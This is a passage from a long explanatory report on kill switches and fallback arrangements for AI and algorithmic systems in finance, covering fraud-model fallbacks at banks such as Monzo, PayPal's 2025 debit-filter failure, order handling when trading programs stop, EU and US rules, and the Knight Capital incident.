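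Some respondents to the FSB's consultation on AI want a similar scale for agents. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor, proposed setting controls by an agent's authority, the harm it could do, whether that harm can be reversed, the systems it connects to and how fast an error would spread. Like the US bank examiners' framework, the proposal ties risk to what a system is allowed to do, because the same model can do far more damage making payments than drafting research summaries. The strongest argument for the use-based view is that a rule written for "AI models" would miss this difference.

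### When the switch does the damage

Doubts about kill switches predate the current debate about AI. The switches attracted wide attention in US markets after August 2012, when a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. A switch might have saved much of the money, but an emergency measure can also add to the losses. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight's staff had made the problem worse by removing new code from the servers where it was working correctly.

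A kill switch can do harm even when it works as intended. If it blocks all of a firm's orders, it also blocks the trades that would have reduced the firm's risk. The alarm may also be false, since a trading program that suddenly sells heavily may be malfunctioning or reacting correctly to news that its supervisor hasn't read yet.

The earlier comparison of costs can be extended to show how sure the person at the switch needs to be. Let *q* be the probability that the system really is faulty, and suppose that staff need *T* hours to find out, during which a system they have switched off stays off. Switching off costs *C* + *rT* whether or not there is a fault. Leaving the system on costs *fT* if there is one and nothing if there isn't, so the expected cost is *qfT*. Switching off is the cheaper choice when

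*q* > (*C* + *rT*) / (*fT*)

In the same invented example, the changeover costs $100,000, the fallback costs $10,000 an hour and the fault costs $60,000 an hour. With a four-hour investigation, the person should switch the system off only if they are more than 58% sure that it is faulty. If an orderly shutdown reduced the changeover cost to zero, that threshold would fall to 17%. Sceptics are therefore right that a crude switch is often best left alone, but a better changeover would justify using the same switch on much weaker evidence of a fault.

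Criminals might also want a bank to use the switch. If they know that its backup rules are weaker than its model, they can gain by poisoning the model until the bank turns it off. Paul's card company would keep its payment service running, as he said, but might let more fraud through than before the attack.

A dishonest employee could do this more directly. GFMA pointed out that a firm may need to *prevent* people from overriding certain AI, such as systems that detect money laundering. It wanted firms to document such decisions in a process where one person makes a change and another checks it. The concern is greater with an off switch, because switching off the system could hide thousands of transactions rather than the one hidden by overriding an alert. This is a good reason to control access to the switch and record every use, but not a reason to have no switch, because a detection system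 can go badly wrong too.

### When the switch stops too little

A switch can also give false comfort if managers believe it will stop the whole system when it stops only part of it. The trade publication A-Team Insight raised this problem about shutting down AI by taking a data centre offline. Firms build trading applications to survive such a loss, so traffic may move to another region, backup systems may start, and queued tasks may still run. The application might slow down without stopping. An AI agent may also have triggered actions in other programs that continue after the firm has cut off the model.

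Measures that protect a service from interruption can defeat the off switch. Automatic backup systems respond to a deliberate shutdown as they would to a crash, unless engineers have built in a way to distinguish the two. A European firm that tests its backups every year under DORA might confirm each time that its trading program restarts within seconds, without ever testing whether anyone can keep it off.

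A-Team Insight recommends emergency stops at several layers, including the infrastructure, the identities and access rights that programs use, the data they can reach, and the workflows they can start. For this to work, the firm has to be able to tell its programs apart. If ten agents share one set of credentials, cancelling it to stop one faulty agent will stop all ten. Stephen T, who replied to the FSB as an individual, recommended tying each agent to a unique identity and an accountable owner.

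A kill switch could give managers false comfort long before an emergency, leading them to approve a riskier system or accept less testing. This is plausible, but it applies to any safety measure, and firms can reduce the danger by testing the switch, as IOSCO advises. However, a test before launch can show only that the program stops in a test environment, not what happens to real orders on a volatile day. The test may also be out of date if a self-learning system has since gained new data sources or connections.

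### One control among several

Supporters can reply that nobody should rely on the switch alone. Certavixx Technologies discussed kill switches for AI agents alongside controls such as prohibited actions, approval checkpoints, two-person authorisation of payments and audit trails. Most of these other controls work before or during an action, so they can prevent harm that a switch could only cut short. On this view, a firm should use the switch when its other controls have failed or when nobody can tell what is wrong.

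The caps that GFMA preferred can make the switch less urgent. Suppose a limit on order size halves the loss from the faulty system in the example, to $30,000 an hour. Over four hours the fault would cost $120,000, while switching off would still cost $140,000. It would then be cheaper to leave the system on for those four hours, even if everyone were certain that it was faulty, and staff could use the time to prepare an orderly shutdown. (This assumes that the losses are purely financial. A bank cannot keep breaking the law because stopping would cost more.)

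But a cap limits only what someone thought to measure. A limit on the size of each order does not prevent a program from sending a million small ones, and a limit on the total does not prevent it from buying the wrong shares. There may be no sensible cap for a fraud model that has learned to ignore a certain kind of theft, because the harm comes from payments the model fails to flag. Self-learning makes such gaps more likely, since a system may develop a fault that did not exist when staff chose the limits. GFMA's "appropriate controls" could therefore leave a firm with many safeguards but no way to stop a system that gets past them.

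## Fraud detection: whether payments can continue without the model

Paul was probably right that a card company can switch off a poisoned fraud model and keep its payment service running, because a bank can approve a payment without a fraud score. But the bank will then be worse at telling fraudulent payments from legitimate ones, and how much worse depends on the fallback.

### From the till to the bank and back

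A card payment request passes from the shop's terminal through the shop's payment provider and a card network such as Mastercard to the customer's bank. Monzo, a British bank with over 12 million customers and no branches, has described how its systems handle these requests. Equipment in its data centres receives the request, and a small program called an edge service forwards it to the software for that type of payment. The bank approves or declines the payment based on several checks by this software, such as whether the card is frozen and whether the account is open. The bank then updates the balance, shows the payment in the customer's app and replies to the network.

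The bank uses the fraud score, along with other inputs, to decide on a payment after it receives the request and before it replies. InfoQ (2025) describes three types of fraud control at Monzo. Detectors flag suspicious activity, action controls recommend a response, and action-selection controls turn the recommendations into one decision. Another component carries out the decision, with rate limits to prevent a faulty control from affecting too many customers. A machine-learning model would most naturally be a detector, so staff could remove it while the other detectors and the later steps kept working.

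The rate limits help if a poisoned model starts blocking honest customers, but not if it starts letting fraud through, because a missed fraud produces no action for them to count.

Payment software usually approves or declines a payment automatically if no fraud score arrives within a fraction of a second. A poisoned model still returns its scores on time, so it doesn't trigger this fallback, and someone has to disconnect the model and tell the software what to use instead.

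Switching to the fallback should cause little disruption. If a terminal loses its connection before the bank's answer arrives, Mastercard sends the bank a reversal request to undo the payment. A bank can rely on this existing routine if payments fail halfway during the switch.

### What can take the model's place

*An AI Kill Switch Is Only Half the Control*, an article from the security vendor Indusface, suggests falling back on an earlier model, fixed rules or human review. A bank can also lower its payment limits, delay some payments, or let the card network decide whether to approve a payment.

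An earlier model is usually the quickest to install because it takes much the same inputs and produces the same kind of score. But it will miss newer kinds of fraud, and it may already be poisoned if the attack began before staff saved it. It also won't help if the fault is in the incoming data, because it will receive the same data.

Fixed rules might refuse a card's fifth purchase in ten minutes, or a purchase in Spain an hour after one in Scotland. Staff can read the rules and see why they blocked a payment, and an attacker can't change them by feeding the bank false examples. But they are crude, so a rule against sudden foreign spending also blocks people on holiday. A criminal can work out the thresholds by trying a few small payments. Rules also become outdated if nobody has maintained them since the model took over.

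Human review is too slow for payments at a till, but it suits bank transfers and online orders, which a bank can hold for an hour or two without much harm.

Lower limits reduce the loss from each fraud, though they don't identify fraud. With a £200 cap, a thief with a stolen card gets £200 at a time instead of £2,000. Most shoppers would never notice the cap, though someone paying for a car repair would. Delays can also reduce losses without identifying fraud. If a bank holds the first transfer to any new recipient until the next day, some victims will recognise the scam in time to stop the payment.

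A card payment can go ahead without any contact with the bank. At a meeting in November 2025, banks, retailers and officials discussed offline limits for chip cards and deferred payments, which airlines use on board, according to the Bundesbank's *Zusammenfassung des 19. Forum Zahlungsverkehr am 5. November 2025* (2025). They were discussing network failures, and they left open who would bear the losses. The same question arises when a bank deliberately approves payments without its usual checks.

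In stand-in processing, the card network answers for a bank that doesn't reply in time. It approves or refuses each payment within limits the bank has set in advance, and later sends the bank a record of its decisions. This keeps cards working even if the bank has halted its whole payment application. But it covers only card payments, and the network may not know the customer's balance or that the customer recently reported a suspicious phone call. The bank normally bears the loss if the network approves a fraudulent payment. If the network uses a model trained on the bank's past decisions, it may repeat the mistakes of the model the bank has just switched off.

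When only the fraud model is faulty, stand-in processing is usually more than a bank needs, because it also bypasses the bank's own checks on balances and frozen cards. The bank would probably do better to use an earlier model or rules for most payments and set a lower limit on the riskiest ones.

### Monzo's reduced bank

Monzo has built its own stand-in, called Monzo Stand-in, a smaller backup banking system on Google's cloud that can take over from the main one, which runs on Amazon's. While it is running, customers can use their cards, withdraw cash, send and receive transfers, check their balances and freeze a card. The app switches to a simpler screen. According to a case study by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the main platform has over 3,000 services (separate programs that each do one job) and Stand-in has only 18. LeadDev's *How Monzo built a ‘Stand-in’ platform to sidestep costly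 outages* (2025) reports that six engineers built it and that it costs 1% of the bank's cloud bill.

The engineers wrote new software for Stand-in instead of copying the old. As Monzo points out, extra data centres don't help if they all run the same faulty program.

The main platform continually sends Stand-in the data it needs, such as balances and card details. When Stand-in approves a payment, it records the decision in a message that the main platform later applies without rechecking it. A customer may therefore become overdrawn if the balance in Stand-in was slightly out of date. Presumably, a fraudulent payment that Stand-in approves also stays approved until an investigator or the customer notices it.

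Staff can have the edge services send only some customers' payments to Stand-in and leave the rest on the main platform. A few customers are always on Stand-in as a test. If the main platform is down completely, Stand-in can connect to the payment networks directly.

In August 2024, an outage of about an hour hit most of Monzo's systems. The bank turned on all of Stand-in, its backup system, for all its customers for the first time, and says cards and transfers kept working. Crowdfund Insider's *Monzo Outage Highlights Backup System, Monzo Stand-In* reports that during a later outage, which lasted several hours, users had payments fail although Monzo had activated Stand-in. Some of those payments may have failed before Monzo switched to Stand-in.

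Stand-in is good evidence that a bank can keep its main payment services running on much simpler software, but weaker evidence about fraud. Monzo's two posts on the system mention checks for frozen cards and closed accounts, but no fraud model. An hour without a fraud model may be tolerable, partly because few criminals will find out in time to exploit it, but a bank that has to rebuild a poisoned model may need its fallback for weeks.

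However, one of Monzo's tests could help detect AI faults. The bank runs a share of real payments through Stand-in as well as the main platform, and compares the two sets of decisions without acting on Stand-in's. Engineers expect some differences and investigate if the number rises. A bank could test its backup fraud rules in the same way. If the model began to approve many payments that the rules would refuse, staff would have an early sign that either the model or the rules had gone wrong. They would need to find out which before adjusting anything, or they might tune the rules to match a poisoned model.

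### What each choice costs

Whether to use the fallback depends on how many honest customers it blocks as well as how much fraud it stops. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a day of £100 each, and 0.1% of them are fraudulent. That makes 1,000 frauds worth £100,000. A poisoned model stops 20% of the fraud and blocks 0.2% of good payments. Fixed rules stop 50% and block 0.4%. With no check, the bank stops no fraud and blocks nobody. (All these figures are invented.)

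| | Fraud let through | Good payments blocked | Daily cost if a blocked payment costs £5 | Daily cost if it costs £20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | £80,000 | 1,998 | £89,990 | £119,960 |
| Fixed rules | £50,000 | 3,996 | £69,980 | £129,920 |
| No check | £100,000 | 0 | £100,000 | £100,000 |

If each blocked payment costs £5, the rules are the cheapest option and having no check is the most expensive. At £20, the order reverses. The rules stop more fraud than the poisoned model, but they cost the most because they turn away twice as many honest customers.

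The bank should use the rules if a blocked payment costs less than about £12.50, and let every payment through if it costs more. Leaving the poisoned model on is never the cheapest option. This result depends on the invented percentages, but it shows that a bank can be sure it should switch a model off without being sure what to replace it with. The cost of a blocked payment is also hard to know, because it includes the customer's call to the bank and perhaps years of lost business if the customer starts using another card.

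The table holds fraud constant, but fraud would rise once criminals noticed the gap. If it rose by 30% with no check and did not rise under the rules, the rules would be slightly cheaper even at £20. Criminals can share news of a gap within hours, so letting every payment through is at best an option for a short outage. European payment regulations require banks to monitor transactions for signs of fraud, so a bank there could hardly choose to have no check.

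A false alarm also costs money. Suppose the model is healthy, stops 80% of fraud and blocks 0.2% of good payments. At £5 per blocked payment, missed fraud and blocked payments together cost £29,990 a day. Switching to the rules would add £39,990 a day to that cost, whereas switching from a poisoned model would save £20,010 a day. Staff choosing between the two should therefore switch to the rules only when they are about two-thirds sure that the model is poisoned. Better rules would lower that threshold.

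These percentages depend on a bank's customers, its rules and the criminals it attracts, so each bank needs to measure its own. It could run the rules alongside the model without acting on their results, and count how often each would have blocked a payment. But when a bank blocks a payment, it may never learn whether the payment was fraudulent. Some banks might let a small random sample of suspicious payments through and wait for complaints, accepting a little fraud to make the comparison fair. Even then, the rules may look better in the test than they would in use, because criminals will start adapting to the rules only after the bank begins to rely on them. During the test, they are still adapting to the model.

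### PayPal's missing filter

PayPal can collect a customer's payment from their bank by direct debit, and it normally filters out suspicious debits before sending them on. The newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung reported that this filter failed completely or mostly in Germany late in the week before Monday 25 August 2025, and that PayPal continued to pass on debits without vetting them.

Some banks' own systems then detected irregularities. The banks couldn't easily separate the good debits from the bad, so on Monday they blocked all PayPal payments. heise online's *Paypal* names Bayerische Landesbank, Hessische Landesbank and DZ Bank, which processes payments for Germany's co-operative banks.

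KPMG's analysis *Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026), which doesn't name PayPal, dates the failure to between Friday evening and Monday morning. It places the banks' reaction slightly later than press reports do, and says the full extent became visible only on Monday evening and could be analysed on Tuesday morning. KPMG gives two reasons for the delay. Many banks check payments in batches on working days, and usually nobody follows up alerts at weekends. Their systems also look for unusual behaviour by individual customers and were not set up to detect large numbers of faulty debits from one large sender.

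Süddeutsche Zeitung put the blocked payments at more than €10 billion without specifying its sources, while a banking source told Reuters that the total was between hundreds of millions and billions, according to Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*. Neither figure shows how much of the money was fraudulent. KPMG describes single debits of several hundred million euros, which no shopper could plausibly owe. A one-line rule capping the size of a consumer debit would have caught those without machine learning.

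This caused trouble for many honest people. Retailers went without their money, and staff had to work through part of the backlog by hand. PayPal treated blocked debits as if customers lacked funds, so it showed them negative balances and said it would try to collect again. According to stol.it, the German savings banks' association said PayPal traffic at its members was back to normal from Tuesday morning, but heise online found that a payment through one savings bank failed on Tuesday evening.

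PayPal was still correcting accounts more than a week later. It said that less than 5% of its roughly 30 million German users had been affected, which could mean up to 1.5 million people, and blamed a "human programming error" in an update (heise online, *Paypal disruptions*). In PayPal's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), its finance chief said that the disruption had taken 1.5 percentage points off the quarter's growth in transaction margin, which is roughly what PayPal keeps after the direct costs of payments. Judging by the company's annual forecast, that comes to something like $50 million, most of it provision for losses. This is small compared with the value of the blocked debits, which suggests that most of those debits were genuine.

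Nobody chose to switch the filter off, and the published accounts do not establish that it used machine learning. The case is therefore evidence about losing a check, not about using an off switch. PayPal kept sending debits without the filter, but the banks that received them blocked them, so customers had an interruption anyway. Whether failing open keeps a service running therefore depends partly on how much unchecked traffic a firm's partners will accept.

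It was also hard to tell from outside that the filter wasn't working, because payments were still going through. A simple alarm on the filter's output might have caught the problem. If a filter normally rejects 2,000 debits an hour and suddenly rejects none, it has probably stopped working. KPMG recommends running critical checks in duplicate, so that a second one takes over if the first fails, and adding rules for sudden surges from one sender.

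Direct debits gave the banks some time to react. The banks stopped many before the money moved, and customers can generally reclaim a direct debit within eight weeks without giving a reason. An instant bank transfer reaches the criminal's account within seconds, so a weekend without fraud checks on instant transfers could do far more lasting damage.

### Whether staff could take over

Continuity plans often name manual review as the fallback. In *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?*, Galletti and Goldman ask whether banks have the staff and skills to run these procedures at scale. They note that banks have cut back their older manual and rule-based procedures while reorganising work around AI. Their opinion article has no staffing figures, but the invented bank gives a rough idea of the problem.

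The healthy model flags 2,798 payments a day, of which 800 are fraudulent. If each investigator settles six cases an hour, the bank needs 20 investigators on duty at all times. The fixed rules flag 4,496 payments a day, or about 187 an hour, which would require 31 or 32 investigators. With only 20 on duty, the queue grows by 67 cases an hour. After one day, about 1,600 payments are waiting, and a newly held payment waits more than 13 hours for a decision. If investigators had to check every payment, the bank would need nearly 7,000 of them on duty.

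People can therefore take over the doubtful cases but not the screening. An automatic system still has to select few enough payments for them to review.

A bank can shorten the queue by asking customers to confirm suspicious payments in its app. This works well for stolen cards, because the real owner will say no, but badly when a criminal has persuaded the customer to make the payment, since the customer will probably confirm it. The bank could also have its investigators look only at large payments, or borrow staff from other departments, who would need training first.

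Investigators who have spent years following up a model's alerts may also have become worse at spotting fraud without it. Medicine offers some evidence of such a decline, though it can't prove anything about banks. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Romańczyk (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which a camera examines the bowel. Four centres in Poland had begun to use AI that helps doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study compared procedures performed without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after.

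The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives figures for 1,443 of these unassisted procedures, carried out by 19 experienced doctors. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795) before the AI arrived and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true drop could be small. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

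The study was observational and did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the patients may have differed or something else may have changed between the seasons. The Decoder also notes that the study covered only one AI system and very experienced doctors, so beginners might respond differently. Other evidence points the opposite way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on research by Okumura and colleagues, called their findings on AI-assisted colonoscopy "a reassuring signal".

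If the effect is real, it appeared within months and in people with long experience. Bank investigators might be more exposed than the Polish doctors in one respect, because the doctors still carried out whole procedures without AI, while an investigator who works only from alerts may never search unflagged payments for fraud. But investigators still judge each case themselves, and that skill may survive well. The ability to write detection rules could be easier to lose. Analysts who mostly approve an AI agent's drafts, as at the large bank in the FSB's example, may find it hard to write good rules quickly after the bank switches the agent off.

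Experts cited by The Decoder recommend regular practice without AI. A bank could do this cheaply by giving each investigator a few payments a week without a score, including some known frauds, and recording how many frauds they catch and how long each case takes. It could then use its own figure for cases per hour to work out how many payments its backup rules can flag before investigators fall behind.

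## Securities trading: what is lost when an application is stopped

Unlike a bank that removes only a fraud model, a trading firm may have to stop its whole application, perhaps because nobody can tell which part is faulty. The firm then has to find out which orders are still open and what it owns, and decide what to do with shares it never meant to keep.

### Where an order can be when the program stops

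Suppose a program issues an order to sell 10,000 shares. The order waits in a queue inside the firm and then goes to the exchange, which acknowledges it. The order stays open until buyers take all the shares, perhaps in several parts, and the exchange reports each part back to the firm. This may take less than a second or most of the day.

While the order is queued, only the firm knows about it. If the queue is only in working memory, stopping the program erases it. This is the only state in which an order can get lost, as Paul feared. The firm can recover the order if the program logs each order before sending it. But a program that restarts 20 minutes later and sends everything in its old queue will be trading on old prices, so it is usually safer to discard the firm's own queued orders. The firm can't do that with a customer's order, and it needs the log to know that the order exists.

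If the program has sent an order but the exchange has not acknowledged it, the firm can't tell whether it arrived. If the order was to sell 10,000 shares, staff may sell 20,000 by wrongly resending it, or none by wrongly assuming it arrived. Message sequence numbers can settle this. In the common messaging standards, each side numbers its messages and records which number is due next from the other side. Suppose the firm's last message was number 5,017 and, on reconnecting, the exchange's next number due is 5,015. The last three messages never arrived. The firm can resend them or tell the exchange to skip them. Skipping them is usually safer if prices have moved. The program has to save its count as it runs, or the count will be lost when the program stops.

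The order no longer depends on the firm's program once the exchange has accepted it. It stays in the market at its old price, and if the share price rises, someone will buy the shares for less than they are now worth. The exchange's record shows which orders are still open. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires EU exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders on request if the member is technically unable to do so, and to cancel orders duplicated by mistake.

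An order may also be partly executed when the program stops. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 shares have been sold. If staff cancel the remaining 6,000 and restart the program from its original instruction, it will try to sell another 10,000, making 14,000 in all. The exchange's execution reports, which carry the order's number, show how much was left to sell.

The worst case for a person taking over is an order that the exchange has executed but the firm has not recorded, because the report arrived after the program stopped. After a sale, for example, the firm's books still show the shares, and a trader who relies on the books may sell them again. The exchange can resend the missing reports. Many firms also receive a second copy of every execution report, known as a drop copy, on a separate connection. Osterrieder's *Kill-Switch Design*, a university teaching exercise, recommends comparing this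 copy with the firm's recorded positions and flagging any mismatch. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires firms that trade by algorithm to check their own logs against the records of exchanges, brokers and clearing houses, in real time where those bodies supply the information in real time.

With a good log and a working connection to the exchange, a firm can probably reconstruct nearly all its orders. Prices will keep moving during the reconstruction, which will take longer if the firm trades on ten exchanges that each number orders differently.

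### The position left behind

A firm can lose money from a change in price when a trading program stops, even if no order has gone missing and the staff know exactly what the firm owns. Suppose, using invented figures, that a program buys shares on one exchange and sells the same shares on another, where the price is slightly higher. It stops after buying £5 million of shares and selling £2 million of them, which leaves the firm with £3 million of shares that it did not intend to hold. If the price falls by 2% before anyone sells them, the firm loses £60,000.

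Now suppose the fault costs £10,000 for each minute the program runs, and that the firm loses nothing beyond the £60,000 by stopping it and staying out of the market. Stopping then saves money only if it ends the fault more than six minutes sooner. If staff could repair the program in four minutes, leaving it on would cost less, but if the repair would take an hour, stopping would save £540,000.

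The £60,000 loss is a bad outcome, not the expected one, because the price could just as well rise. The size of the loss also depends on how long the firm holds the shares, since typical price movements grow roughly with the square root of time. If a share typically moves 2% over a London trading day of eight and a half hours, it will move about 0.28% in ten minutes, which is £8,400 on £3 million. A firm whose trader can take over and sell within ten minutes would therefore have a break-even point of less than one minute. In practice it would be somewhat longer, because selling £3 million of shares quickly pushes the price down, and prices may be unusually volatile on the day something goes wrong.

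The calculation assumes that the faulty program would have finished the sale. If the fault is in the part that sells, leaving the program on will not offset the £3 million either. The fault then causes the exposure, so staff shouldn't count it as a cost of stopping.

### Ways to stop a trading program

Firms can design a stop so that it leaves a smaller position behind. Suppose that, of the same £3 million of shares, the program has an open order to sell £1 million and has not yet sent orders for the other £2 million.

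| Design | The £1m open sale | The other £2m | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block new orders | Stays open and may execute | Unsold | Open orders keep their old prices |
| Cancel all orders | The exchange removes it | Unsold | The firm keeps the full £3m |
| Cancel on disconnection | The exchange removes it when the connection drops | Unsold | A faulty program may stay connected |
| Allow only trades that reduce positions | Stays open and may execute | The program can still sell it | The position records may be wrong |
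| Hand over to a trader | The trader keeps or cancels it | The trader sells it, more slowly | Someone has to be ready, with current records |

A block on new orders works best when it is placed between the program and the exchange. It is the natural way to stop a program that is sending bad orders very fast. The block must let cancellations through, or the firm cannot withdraw the orders it already has in the market.

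Cancelling on disconnection covers a firm whose computer or line has failed, leaving it unable to cancel its own orders. Many exchanges offer this service, though some exclude orders meant to last several days. An interruption of a second or two may be enough to remove every order. But the service gives little protection against a program that has learned to trade badly, because such a program will usually stay connected, just as a poisoned fraud model keeps returning its scores on time.

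Allowing only trades that reduce positions gives the best result in the example, since the firm can end up with no exposure. But this depends on accurate records. If the firm missed a report that buyers had taken the £1 million open order, its records would show £3 million of shares when it owned £2 million. The program would sell all £3 million and leave the firm owing £1 million of shares it didn't have. The gate must also account for positions that offset each other. If a firm owns shares and has sold futures (contracts to trade at a set price on a later date) as protection, selling the shares reduces one position but leaves the futures with nothing to offset.

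In a handover, a trader receives a list of open orders and positions and works through them with different software. The firm can automate part of this. In Osterrieder's exercise, if losses reach $10 million within five minutes, the system cancels all open orders and then closes the firm's positions over the next 15 minutes instead of selling everything at once. Osterrieder adds that the firm must be able to stop the safety software too, because a corrupted safety program could do as much damage as a corrupted trading program.

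A firm can combine these options. It could block any order that increases risk, check its records against the exchange's, cancel the orders that look wrong, and pass the rest to a trader. Blocking takes an instant and requires little judgement, so it makes sense to do it first.

### Why cancelling everything can do harm

Cancelling every order is simple, and staff do not need to know which ones are bad. But in the example, it removes the £1 million sale that was about to cut the firm's exposure by a third. It also removes protective orders, such as an instruction waiting at the exchange to sell if the price falls by 3%. These would have limited the firm's losses while nobody was watching the position closely.

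A firm may also lose out if it cancels a good order and re-enters it later. Exchanges commonly fill orders at the same price in the sequence they arrive, so the re-entered order goes to the back of the queue. If a broker cancels a purchase it is making for a pension fund because an unrelated algorithm has failed, the fund may have to pay more for its shares an hour later.

A cancellation can also arrive too late. If a buyer takes the shares just before the cancellation reaches the exchange, the sale stands. Staff who assume that every order was cancelled will then have the wrong figure for the firm's position, so they need to wait for the exchange to confirm each cancellation.

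The firm's own safeguards can also slow the cancellation of its orders. EU rules require a firm to limit how many messages it sends, counting cancellations as well as new orders. A firm with 50,000 open orders and a limit of 1,000 messages a second would need 50 seconds to cancel them one by one. It can avoid this delay if the exchange accepts a single message that cancels all of them, or if the firm's engineers exempt emergency cancellations from the limit.

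Cancelling every open order is probably still right when staff can't tell the good orders from the bad ones. It does more harm when the firm is halfway through a trade than when it is only quoting prices to buy and sell, because cancelling quotes on both sides leaves the firm's position much the same. If the firm can identify which program sent each order, it can cancel only the orders from the program being stopped.

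### EU and US rules

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective risk controls and to plan for failures of their trading systems. The European Commission set out the details in Regulation 2017/589. The emergency cancellation mentioned earlier is in Article 12, and it covers customers' orders as well as the firm's own. Firms must also be able to do the following:

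- identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or customer responsible for each order (also Article 12)
- manage outstanding orders and positions by alternative means (Article 14)
- shut down an algorithm or system "without creating disorderly trading conditions" (also Article 14)

They must also have a policy on when to use the emergency cancellation, and review and test their continuity arrangements every year.

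The regulation therefore covers positions as well as open orders, but it protects the market more than the firm. In the example, the firm could sell its £3 million of shares slowly over an afternoon without disturbing the market, lose £60,000, and still comply with the law. Paul's version of the proposal would require trading to continue, whereas the regulation requires a firm's plans to provide for a timely resumption only "where appropriate".

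One provision amounts to an automatic off switch. Firms must count how many times an algorithmic strategy repeats, and after a preset number the trading system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Monitoring systems must also raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event, and firms must have a process for responding, including an orderly withdrawal from the market if necessary.

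The US relies more on checks before an order reaches the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers with direct access to exchanges. They must have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm or a customer above preset credit or capital limits. They must review them regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

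The US rule as adopted does not mention a kill switch. A firm that blocks every bad order hardly needs one, but if a bad order gets through, the firm has to know when and how to stop. The European approach is more explicit about this. The US rule lets firms choose their own methods and may leave them unsure whether they have done enough.

### What supervisors have found since 2025

The UK kept the EU regulation after leaving the EU. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the UK's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls to check orders before they reached the market. At many, an order that breached a control could not leave the firm's own servers.

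The weaknesses were mostly in testing and responsibility. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or covered too few market conditions. Some firms had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for the controls. This would matter in an emergency, when someone has to decide within minutes. The review has no separate finding on emergency cancellation or on whether the firms could shut down without leaving positions open. The FCA worked from the firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings, which would give only limited evidence of how well a stop works in a live market.

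European supervisors also concentrated on controls before trading. After a flash crash (a sudden, brief collapse in prices) in Nordic markets in 2022, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators examined these controls across the EU in 2024. Most firms had them, but how they applied and governed them varied and was "not always robust", according to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). Supervisors have published much more about preventing bad orders than about stopping a program that is already trading.

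In its non-binding February 2026 briefing, ESMA says that a firm should be able to suspend an outside supplier's algorithm without the supplier's consent or help. Traders should not be able to override a firm's hard limits on their own, or get around them by splitting a large order into small ones. Firms should also consider retesting an algorithm after changing its kill switch or retraining a machine-learning component. ESMA warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A program that retrains every night could change in this way.

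ESMA notes that neither MiFID II nor the 2017 regulation specifically addresses AI. It advises supervisors to check how firms account for AI in their yearly self-assessments. The duties to cancel orders and shut down safely apply to self-learning programs because they cover trading algorithms in general.

### Knight Capital

Official reports describe two stoppages in detail, at the US broker Knight Capital and at the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Neither involved a learning system, so they are evidence about what happens to orders and positions, but not about faults that arise from learning.

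Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. A router called SMARS received customers' orders (parent orders) from other parts of the firm, split them into smaller ones (child orders), and sent those to exchanges. The following account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

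In late July 2012, a Knight technician missed one of the router's eight servers when installing new code, and nobody checked. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. On 1 August, the seven updated servers processed orders with this setting correctly, but on the eighth the orders started Power Peg.

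Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it completed the parent order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. As a result, Power Peg kept sending child orders without limit. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information never reached the router.

The router turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders in about 45 minutes, and traded more than 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of other shares it had sold but did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

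Knight had several chances to notice the problem. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw positions piling up in an account that held trades the firm's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't block orders. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

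Knight had no procedure for halting the router, and its technicians tried to repair it while it was trading. In one attempt, they rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working correctly. This left the old, faulty function active on all eight servers, and more incoming orders triggered it. Blocking new orders would have worked without any diagnosis. The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

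Cancelling all open orders would have helped Knight much less than blocking new ones. Millions of the child orders had already executed, and the router would have replaced any that Knight cancelled. The EU regulation's emergency cancellation would not have been enough by itself. The regulation's limit on repeated executions comes closer to what Knight needed, as does ESMA's advice to compare the running total of child orders with the size of the parent order.

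Knight lost money on unwanted positions rather than lost orders. The positions totalled about $6.65 billion, and the loss came to about 7% of that. If the positions had built up at an even pace and lost the same share of their value, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The router handled roughly 1% of trading in US-listed shares, and customers would have had to send their orders elsewhere if it had been stopped. That disruption would have been small beside a loss averaging $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

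The market access rule had applied to Knight for over a year by then. Knight's compliance review had found its controls satisfactory but did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

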